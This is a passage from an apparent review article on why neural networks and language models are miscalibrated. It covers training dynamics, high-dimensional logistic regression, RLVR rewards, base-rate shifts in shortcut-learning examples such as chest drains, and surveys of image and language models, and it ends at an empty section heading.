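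The LifeEval question set avoids a problem that affects most calibration tests. An answer to a single question is normally either right or wrong, so researchers need many answers with similar confidence to estimate accuracy. LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, asks it to guess the age at which the person will die, and then asks how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability for each guess, so researchers can compare it directly with the model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%.

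## Theoretical reasons why accuracy and calibration come apart

Because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes a classifier's confidence but not its accuracy. For a two-class network that is right 90% of the time, a multiplier near zero brings every confidence close to 50%, and a very large one brings every confidence close to 100%. Average confidence rises steadily with the multiplier, so exactly one multiplier makes it equal to the accuracy. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a recalibration method that searches for the temperature, the inverse of the multiplier, at which average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data.

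A model's confidence therefore depends on the training objective, the amount of data and the mix of cases in the training set, rather than on its accuracy. Any of these three can make the confidence too high or too low.

### Confidence keeps growing after the training errors are gone

A network classifies a training example correctly when the true class has the highest logit, but the cross-entropy loss on that example stays positive unless the true class has a probability of 1. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the training error has reached zero, as Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. It does this by raising the probabilities of answers that are already right, which larger weights make possible by producing larger logits.

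Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right, and the logit of the class it chooses is always higher than the other by the same amount, *s*. On new cases the gap is also *s*, but the network chooses the wrong class 10% of the time. As training increases *s*, the two losses move apart:

| Logit gap *s* | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
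| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 90% |

The test loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the confidence equals the test accuracy. The training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, because high confidence raises the loss only on mistakes, and the model makes none on the training set.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens in linear classifiers. Their result assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. It also assumes ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step and no penalty on large weights. Under these conditions no finite weight vector minimises the loss, since moving further along a separating vector always lowers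 it. After *t* steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, which has finite solutions.

The direction of the weights determines the model's answers, and the longer the weights are, the more confident it is in them. During training, the direction converges but the length grows without limit, so confidence approaches 100% on almost every case, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the final direction misclassifies even one test case, the test loss eventually grows in proportion to ln t, where t is the number of training steps. This growth is slow because doubling ln t requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to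 1,000,000. Training of real networks therefore stops well short of the limit.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the size of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If the misclassified images account for nearly all of the final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class.

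Mukhoti and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data. After pass 150, the test loss and the ECE both rose. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase in test loss came from misclassified images, on which the network was becoming more confident. In a similar experiment by Guo and colleagues with 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose. Longer training can therefore improve accuracy while worsening calibration.

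If growing weights cause the overconfidence, limiting their growth should reduce it. Guo and colleagues tested weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that stronger penalties kept improving calibration well beyond the point where accuracy was best. Mukhoti and colleagues instead changed the loss to

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

where p is the probability of the true class and γ is a number the researcher chooses. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 contributes only 1% of its cross-entropy loss, so there is much less to gain from raising p further. The last-layer weights of the cross-entropy network overtook those of the focal-loss networks between passes 150 and 250, as miscalibration set in, and the focal-loss networks ended up better calibrated. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule in general, so part of its benefit may come from a pull towards lower confidence that happens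 to offset the overconfidence.

Stopping training early is a less satisfactory remedy. Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of the cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on validation data, which improved test ECE but significantly increased test error.

These experiments suggest that the mechanism also operates in deep networks, but the theorem covers them only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. The mechanism produces overconfidence only when the network makes mistakes on new cases, because 100% confidence would be correct for a network that made none.

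### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

Even a model that cannot fit its training data perfectly can be overconfident. Logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit z, and converts the logit to a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the labels come from such a model with true weights w\*, so that the classifier has the correct form and only the weights are unknown.

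Logistic regression weights fitted by minimising cross-entropy can be too large in magnitude even with five or ten examples per feature. According to textbooks, the weights are nearly unbiased when examples far outnumber features, and a common rule of thumb treats five or ten examples per feature as enough. Sur and Candès (2018) tested this rule in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. With 4,000 examples and 800 features, the fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times the true ones. With ten examples per feature, the factor was still 1.17. This factor grows as the relation between features and labels gets stronger, and approaches 1 only as the number of features becomes negligible relative to the number of examples. The theory assumes independent Gaussian features, but simulated genetic data, in which each feature could only be 0, 1 or 2, gave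 the same inflation.

The weights are too large because the fit uses chance patterns in the training labels as well as real ones, which makes the labels appear more predictable than they are. Chance patterns also turn the weights away from their true direction. For standard Gaussian inputs, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the true probability behind a prediction of p:

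P(y = 1 | prediction = p) = E[ σ( (‖w\*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w\*‖ sin θ · Z ) ]

Here ŵ is the fitted weight vector, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, θ is the angle between ŵ and w\*, σ⁻¹(p) is the predicted logit, and Z is a standard normal variable. The first term shrinks the predicted logit when the fitted weights are too long or point the wrong way. The second term represents the part of the true weights that the fit missed, and it averages to zero. But σ flattens at high logits, so an upward deviation raises the probability by less than an equal downward deviation lowers it. For predictions above 50%, both terms usually make the true probability lower than p.

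Putting Sur and Candès's values for the size and spread of the fitted weights into this formula gives the accuracy at each confidence level. With five examples per feature, predictions of 80%, 95% and 99% are right only about 63%, 75% and 85% of the time. With ten examples per feature, a 95% prediction is right about 87% of the time. In the five-example case, a temperature between 2.6 and 2.7 corrects all three predictions almost exactly, although the error comes partly from weights that point in the wrong direction.

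Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression is overconfident at every level between 50% and 100% under four conditions:

- The labels come from a logistic model.
- The inputs are standard Gaussian.
- The fit has no penalty on large weights.
- The number of features *d* and the number of examples *n* grow together, with *d/n* approaching a fixed, sufficiently small value.

The overconfidence is roughly proportional to *d/n*, so doubling the data halves it. It doesn't require many parameters per example, and a small amount remains even with 100 examples per feature. The fourth condition matters because in classical theory, where the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, the calibration error at any level is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

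The theory matched simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in five classes, about eight images per feature. The classifier was overconfident, and it was even more overconfident when they replaced the real labels with labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, which guaranteed that the classifier had the correct form. The overconfidence can therefore arise without a mismatch between a simple model and real images.

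Classifiers of this kind are not always overconfident. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for σ that makes the classifier underconfident, although in simulations this happened only for predictions between 50% and 51%. Penalising large weights also generally reduces overconfidence in their model. They leave nonlinear models such as neural networks to future work.

Training data become linearly separable when there are too many features or the relation between features and labels is too strong. Sur and Candès note that when the labels are unrelated to the features, this happens below two examples per feature. When the data are separable, the best-fitting weights are infinite and the model's confidence grows for as long as training continues, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

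### Rewards for correct answers alone

Both mechanisms described so far arise under cross-entropy, which favours the true probabilities when there is enough data. Nakkiran and colleagues' "easy wins" argument depends on this property. In a later stage of training, some language models sample answers and receive a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. This objective does not favour the true probabilities even with unlimited data.

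Take a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. Let q be the probability that the model gives A. The expected cross-entropy loss and the expected reward are:

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, the share of questions on which A is right, but the reward is highest at q = 1. A model that gives A 70% of the time earns an average of 0.58 per question, while one that always gives A earns 0.70. The model that earns the most reward therefore has option probabilities and agreement between samples that both indicate 100% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

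If the reward depends only on the answer, a model gets the same reward whether it verbalizes 70% or 100% confidence. The reward therefore neither pushes the stated confidence towards certainty nor corrects it. To encourage calibration, the developer has to include the stated confidence c in the reward, for instance by subtracting the Brier score of each answer. If the model answers 70% of these questions correctly, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7.

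Developers often limit how far this training goes by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the earlier model's probabilities. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, multiplied by a chosen weight β. The best q is then below 1, and its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), equal those of the earlier model plus 0.4/β. Starting from a calibrated 0.70, a penalty weight of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.86, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.99. The theory predicts the direction of the error, but the size depends on the settings of each training run and has to be measured on trained models.

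Temperature scaling can lower these probabilities as long as they still differ between easy and hard questions. If a model assigns 100% to every answer, rescaling can't identify which answers were doubtful.

### Base rates and the chest-drain shortcut

The pneumonia model that read only hospital tokens was perfectly calibrated at two hospitals but overconfident at a third. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats shortcut learning in general as a calibration problem of this kind. Its example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A drain on an X-ray is therefore a sign that someone has already diagnosed and treated the patient, not a feature of the disease.

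Suppose half of 400 patients are ill, and three quarters of the ill and one quarter of the well have a drain:

| | Ill | Well | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |
| No drain | 50 | 150 | 0.25 |

A model that uses only the drain assigns a 0.75 probability of illness to patients with a drain and 0.25 to patients without one. It predicts "ill" for the first group and "well" for the second, both with 75% confidence. It is right for 300 of the 400 patients, so its accuracy is also 75% and its ECE is zero.

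At a second hospital, half of the patients are again ill, but drains are unrelated to illness, so each of the four cells contains 100 patients. The model gives the same probabilities as before, so its confidence stays at 75%, but its accuracy falls to 50% and its ECE is 0.25. Only the base rates within the two groups have changed, from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.50 in both, while the model and the overall base rate are the same.

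### Moving a score from one base rate to another

Bayes' rule shows how much a change in base rate should change a calibrated probability. Write π for the base rate of illness in a group, r for a patient's probability of illness, and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the patient's other features are among the ill than among the well. In terms of odds,

r / (1 − r) = LR × π / (1 − π)

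If the base rate changes to π\* but ill patients and well patients each look the same as before, LR stays the same. The new probability r\* satisfies the same equation with π\* in place of π. Dividing one equation by the other removes LR:

r\* / (1 − r\*) = [r / (1 − r)] × [π\* / (1 − π\*)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Solving for r\* gives the formula that Kina and Petersen use:

r\* = (π\*/π) r / [ (π\*/π) r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ]

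Suppose a patient has a 0.9 probability of illness in a group with a base rate of 0.75. The patient's odds of illness are 9 to 1 and the group's are 3 to 1, so the patient's other features multiply the odds by 3. If the base rate were 0.5, the group's odds would be 1 to 1, and the same factor would give the patient odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

The correction adds the same number to the logit of every patient's predicted probability in the group, here −ln 3, or about −1.10. For patients without a drain, whose base rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5, it adds about 1.10.

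The formula requires a score that is calibrated within the group, and it fails if the disease looks different at the new hospital, for example because the patients there are at an earlier stage. The formula also cannot add information. It turns both of the drain-only model's probabilities into 0.5, which is calibrated at the second hospital but useless for diagnosis.

### Why training calibrates each group to its own base rate

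Ordinary training favours group-specific base rates, so the drain-only model isn't a contrived exception. If a model gave every patient with a drain a probability of 0.5, its average cross-entropy loss for those patients would be 0.69. Changing the probability to 0.75, the group's base rate, lowers the loss to 0.56. A model can lower its loss in the same way for any group it can recognise from the input, even if nobody has labelled the group.

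Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this into a theorem. They compare a model with the best possible predictor, one that has access to both the input features and each case's group. The excess risk is the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that predictor's. For squared error, they prove that

average calibration gap within groups ≤ 4 √(excess risk)

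A model with an excess risk of 0.0001 has an average gap of at most 0.04. For a single group, the limit is 2√(excess risk / the group's share of cases), so it is loosest for small groups. At the same excess risk, the gap could be as large as 0.20 in a group that makes up 1% of cases. Liu and colleagues also show that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case.

The excess risk is small only if the model is flexible enough, has enough data, and can infer the group from the features wherever the group matters. Patients with chest drains meet the last condition because the drains are visible on the X-ray. Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on census data and on records of defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. Models trained without any fairness constraint came fairly close to calibration in many groups, even when they did not use group membership.

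As they point out, a score that gives every case its group's average outcome is also calibrated within groups. The drain-only model scores cases this way.

Calibration within groups conflicts with another property a diagnostic model should have, which is that patients with the same disease get the same score on average, whether or not they have a drain. The drain-only model gives ill patients a score of 0.75 if they have a drain and 0.25 if they don't. Liu and colleagues prove that when base rates differ between groups and the outcome is uncertain, any model with a low enough excess risk has such a gap. Better training on the same data therefore tends to preserve the dependence on drains.

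Kina and Petersen propose calibrating all groups to one common base rate instead, and tested this on chest X-rays. Their post-training version fits a separate correction for each group, so using it requires knowing at prediction time whether each patient has a drain.

### What a single temperature can repair

Most shortcut models also use some genuine evidence. Suppose a lung finding appears in three quarters of the ill and one quarter of the well, independently of the drain, and a model combines both features correctly for the first hospital. At the second hospital, each combination of features describes a quarter of the patients:

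| Drain | Lung finding | Model's probability of illness | True share ill at second hospital | Probability after a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before scaling, the model predicts an average probability of illness of 0.70 for patients with a drain and 0.30 for those without. Half of each group is ill, so the model overestimates illness among patients with a drain and underestimates it among the rest.

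With the best single temperature, which is 2, the predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 are correct. Half of the patients given 0.50 are ill, so a reliability diagram for all patients lies exactly on the diagonal. But the true probability for these patients is 0.25 if they have a drain and 0.75 if they don't. No temperature can separate them, but subtracting 1.10 from the original logits of patients with a drain and adding 1.10 to those of the others corrects all four rows.

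Average accuracy can hide differences between groups, just as a pooled reliability diagram can. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 95.1% average accuracy and 62.6% accuracy in the worst group for ordinary training on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

Clarté and colleagues' results for eight image classifiers are mostly consistent with uniform overconfidence. Every fitted temperature was above 1, and temperature scaling lowered every ECE. For one network on the 100-class image set, a temperature of 2.14 cut the ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%. Another network on the same images had an ECE of 5.3% before scaling, and its best temperature, 1.07, lowered it only to 4.6%. Temperature scaling couldn't correct most of that network's error, though the pooled figures don't show whether the error differed between groups.

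Three of the four causes would produce general overconfidence, so the change in calibration after applying a single temperature cannot show which of them is responsible. Telling them apart requires a second check, such as training for longer, adding data, or comparing a model before and after reward training. The causes can also act together, for example when a network relies on a shortcut and has trained for too long.

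| Cause | Predicted error | Effect of one temperature | Check that helps identify the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training continues after the training errors are gone | Overconfidence that grows with training time, while test error stays level or falls | Removes most of it | Track test loss and weight size late in training |
| Too few examples per feature | Overconfidence at every level, roughly proportional to *d/n* | Removes nearly all of it in the logistic example | Retrain with more data |
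| Reward for correct answers alone | Confidence close to 100% even on doubtful questions | Lowers the average, but cannot restore lost differences between answers | Compare the model before and after reward training |
| Base rates differ between groups and then change | Calibrated on familiar data; elsewhere, probabilities too high in one group and too low in another | Can correct the pooled diagram, but not the groups | Draw a reliability diagram for each group |

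## What surveys of trained models have found

Surveys measure the accuracy and calibration of many trained models on the same test data. They show how common miscalibration is and which design and training choices tend to accompany it. They are weaker evidence about causes, because two published models usually differ in size, architecture, training data and training length at once. Comparisons are most informative when researchers changed only one of these factors.

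### Image classifiers

The 2017 survey by Guo and colleagues covered 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. Eleven had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Four were above 10%, all on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in every case except one text classifier that started at 0.85%.

ECEs are hard to compare between models with different accuracies, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. A model overconfident at every confidence level therefore can't have an ECE above its error rate. ResNet-110 gets 6.2% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, so its ECE of 4.6% is about three quarters of the maximum. The last column of the table gives this share for several of the networks. LeNet-5 is a five-layer design from 1998, and the ResNets are much deeper and date from the 2010s.

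| Test set | Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 55.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 72.2% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 84.4% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 77.7% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 25% |
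| House numbers | ResNet-152 variant | 98.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 22% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the newer network was more accurate than LeNet-5 but worse calibrated. After temperature scaling, its ECE was no higher than LeNet-5's. Almost all of its extra miscalibration was therefore uniform overconfidence, which one fitted number per network could remove. The house-number network had a low ECE, but relative to its few errors it was about as overconfident as the ImageNet network.

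Guo and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew substantially when they added layers to a ResNet of fixed width, and when they widened one of fixed depth. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. They wrote that they could not claim these choices caused the miscalibration. A larger network fits its training set more completely, so the extra overconfidence could come from continuing to train after the training errors are gone rather than from size itself.

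In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that calibration was no longer getting worse as networks improved. Many researchers had expected it to, based on the 2017 results. The tests used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and dozens of altered or harder versions of it. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs that don't use the convolutional filters of earlier image networks, were among the most accurate models and also among the best calibrated. They kept this advantage after temperature scaling, so average confidence alone doesn't explain it.

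Within most model families, larger models had lower error but slightly higher ECE, as in 2017. But at any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, a family of ResNets, and changing a BiT model's size did not close the gap.

The amount of pretraining data, meaning the images a model learns from before its final training on ImageNet, did not explain it either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for one of the smaller models and 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4% for a larger one, with no clear trend in either. Longer pretraining, however, made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Since neither size nor the amount of pretraining data fully explained it, Minderer and colleagues suggested, by elimination, that architecture was responsible.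 They described the role of convolutions as speculation.

Under distribution shift, the effect of size reversed in most families. As blur, pixelation and similar damage to the images increased, ECE generally rose, but more slowly for larger models. Models that were accurate and well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs also tended to do well on drawings and on photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong.

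Small differences in ECE may matter less than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models in a setting like the clinic's, where a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 percentage points lower. The more accurate model had a lower overall penalty at every penalty setting they tested, as long as it declined no more than 70% of cases. This result doesn't apply to large calibration gaps such as ResNet-110's 16.5%.

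### Size and pretraining in language models

Early surveys of language models reached conflicting conclusions about size. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* tested T5, a text model from Google, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on question answering. The larger version of UnifiedQA was better on both counts:

| UnifiedQA | Accuracy, first group of question sets | ECE | Accuracy, harder question set | ECE |
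|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 76.9% | 9.5% | 43.7% | 22.2% |
| 11 billion parameters | 81.6% | 6.7% | 47.9% | 17.5% |

These ECEs are not comparable with those in the image surveys because they include the probability of every candidate answer, not only the chosen one. The question-answering training had a much larger effect than model size. Before that training, the 3-billion-parameter T5 had an accuracy of 31.3% and an ECE of 23.1% on the first group of question sets.

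The same study shows that a temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. The best temperature was 1.35 on the questions used for fitting but 1.13 on the test questions. Using 1.35 on the test questions overcorrected, and answers with high confidence became underconfident.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, disputed the claims that larger models and pretrained models are better calibrated. They trained the language models T5 and RoBERTa on tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, varying one factor at a time, including the number of training examples, the number of training steps, model size and whether the model was pretrained.

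Most of these factors had the same effect. While a model was still learning the task, accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Once accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising, and ECE rose with it. This second stage matches the theory that training keeps raising confidence after it stops correcting mistakes.

Chen and colleagues use the two stages to explain how the conflicting findings can both be right. Earlier studies that found large models better calibrated used difficult questions, on which accuracy was still rising with model size. On a set of Yahoo questions covering ten topics, accuracy had levelled off, and larger models had higher ECEs. UnifiedQA's accuracy was still rising, by four to five points between the two sizes.

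Their second argument is less convincing. They report that larger models and pretrained models were consistently more confident in their wrong answers, and treat this as a sign of poor calibration. But confidence in wrong answers measures how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can rise even when calibration is perfect. For example, a model that reports 60% confidence on every case and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. The second model makes only a quarter as many mistakes, but its confidence in them is 90% rather than 60%.

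The clearest failures in the study occurred when the dataset changed. T5 learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another on a dataset called MNLI, and had 86.5% accuracy and an ECE of 8.4% there. On HANS, the dataset that penalises word matching, its accuracy fell to 55.1%, close to guessing, but its average confidence was still 92.4%, so its ECE was 37.3%. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 2.8% on MNLI but only to 28.9% on HANS. One would expect these results from a model that matches words, but other weaknesses could produce them too, and the ECE alone doesn't identify which words T5 used.

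A model's calibration isn't always worse on a new dataset. T5 trained on a difficult set of sentiment examples had 78.5% accuracy and an ECE of 8.4%. On an easier set of reviews it had 90.0% accuracy and an ECE of 4.5%, and on a third set its ECE was 8.7%, almost the same as on the first. ECE on new data partly reflects how hard the data are.

Confidence can also be high when no answer could be right. T5 trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative had an average confidence of 84.5% on strings of random words. When trained on the ten Yahoo topics, it averaged 57.0%. Part of this difference comes from the number of classes, because the top probability must be at least 50% with two classes but only 10% with ten.

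### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

More recent surveys compare methods of post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions paired with correct answers, using the cross-entropy loss. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its reasoning before answering and receives a reward only if its final answer is correct. In theory, this reward pushes the model's confidence towards 100%.

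In January 2026, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*). They trained the models on 500 examples for each of two tasks, answering commonsense questions and detecting unsafe prompts. They tested each task on two datasets, one of them not used in training, and measured confidence as the probability of the final answer label. The table averages their results over the three models and four test sets. Its last row is a modified form of RLVR.

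| Version | Average accuracy | Average ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 6.3% | 37% |
| RLVR | 86.0% | 13.3% | 95% |
| RLVR with a calibration term | 86.3% | 8.5% | 62% |

RLVR gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning but about twice the ECE. The models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR, although according to the abstract RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models". RLVR lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set, but only because the models made fewer mistakes. The average ECE was 92% of the error rate before RLVR and 95% afterwards (last column), so the models were no better calibrated and still almost certain of every answer.

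The experiment is a poor test of whether RLVR causes overconfidence, because RLVR had almost no room to raise the probabilities of the answer labels. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the original models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the labels already had a probability above 0.99.

The researchers then investigated why the probabilities were so high. They replaced the model's reasoning in a response with text from another question that led to a different answer, and let the model answer again. It switched to the answer implied by the new text in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability of the label therefore measures how clearly the preceding text points to an answer, and is a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

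Michael and colleagues ran into the same problem. They had planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but found that once a model's reasoning names an answer, the probability of the matching label is heavily biased. So option probabilities are a reasonable measure of confidence when a model answers immediately, but a poor one when it reasons first.

The fine-tuned models answered directly, while the RLVR models reasoned before answering. Their ECEs could therefore differ because of the training objective, the reasoning, or both.

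The modified form of RLVR is a cleaner comparison because its models also reason before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues kept the usual reward for the reasoning but trained the answer label separately. They trained the label's probability towards 1 if the answer was right, and trained all the options towards equal probabilities if it was wrong. ECE was lower than with ordinary RLVR in all 12 combinations, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.7 points. Reasoning therefore does not inevitably make the answer label overconfident. All of these results come from one family of fairly small models.

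The survey also shows that a single ECE value reveals little about the cause of miscalibration. On the commonsense questions, the original 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 16.8%, almost the same as ResNet-110's 16.5% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's probabilities varied but were too high across their range, and scaling with a single temperature nearly corrected them. The language model gave almost every answer a probability near 1 because it had already stated the answer in its reasoning.

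### Stated confidence and difficulty

Michael and colleagues found that models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by nine points on average, but the gap varied widely between question sets. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, the 11 models averaged 58.6% accuracy and tended to be overconfident. On science questions and school reading passages, where accuracy was much higher, every model except the smallest was underconfident. The law school result is based on 86 of the original 230 questions, because the analysis kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

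Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. Random noise in confidence is enough to produce it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in a survey therefore depends partly on its mix of questions, and the same models could look overconfident if the researchers had chosen harder questions or underconfident if they had chosen easier ones.

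LifeEval, the set of questions about age at death, varies the difficulty of questions without changing their subject, since only the person's details and the required precision change. The models were far too confident when a guess had to be within one year of the correct age, but underconfident when it had to be within 20 years. At 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. From the one-year margin to the 20-year margin, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

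LifeEval also shows how much calibration can vary between models with nearly equal accuracy. The highest possible average was 56.8%, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. The last column of the table gives the increase in overconfidence as the questions get harder. A value of 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty, and 0 means that it falls as fast as accuracy does.

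| Model | Type | Average probability of being right | Average stated confidence | ECE | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 6.3% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 14.2% | 0.94 |
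| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 18.5% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7% | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than ten times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though their accuracies differed by less than one point. The two Llama models differ mainly in size, and the larger one was more accurate but worse calibrated, another exception to the rule that larger language models are better calibrated.

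The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

This difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Michael and colleagues told the chat models to reason step by step on these questions too, so both groups reasoned before answering. The groups also differ in size and age. The chat group includes an 8-billion-parameter model and several models from 2024, while most of the reasoning models are larger and come from 2025. The newest models in the survey date from 2025, so its figures don't cover the frontier models released since.

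### Longer reasoning

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tried to test the effect of reasoning length directly by changing only how much one model, Llama-3.1-8B, could reason. They used limits of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. They hypothesized that a model commits to an answer in its first few tokens and that later tokens mostly support it, so longer reasoning would raise the model's confidence whether or not the answer was right. They predicted that ECE would first fall, as reasoning corrected simple mistakes, and then rise.

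The results they report do not show the predicted rise:

| Reasoning limit | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 73.2% | 10.4% |
| 512 tokens | 65.3% | 5.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | Above the 512-token level | 1.5% |

ECE fell as the limit increased, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that this doesn't match a simple U-shape. They also state that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every limit. The ECE values and this statement can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. An ECE of 1.5% means a difference of at most 1.5 points.

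The sample is also very small. The study used 47 trick questions, each asked three times at every reasoning limit, and only 574 of 1,368 requests to the two models gave a response that could be scored. If the missing responses were mostly on hard questions, or mostly from one limit, the comparison would be biased. Some wrong answers recurred with full confidence when the model was allowed to reason for longer, which fits the hypothesis, but a few examples can't show how often this happens. The second model, Llama-3.3-70B, ran only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about reasoning length.

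## Evidence from attribution methods on trained models

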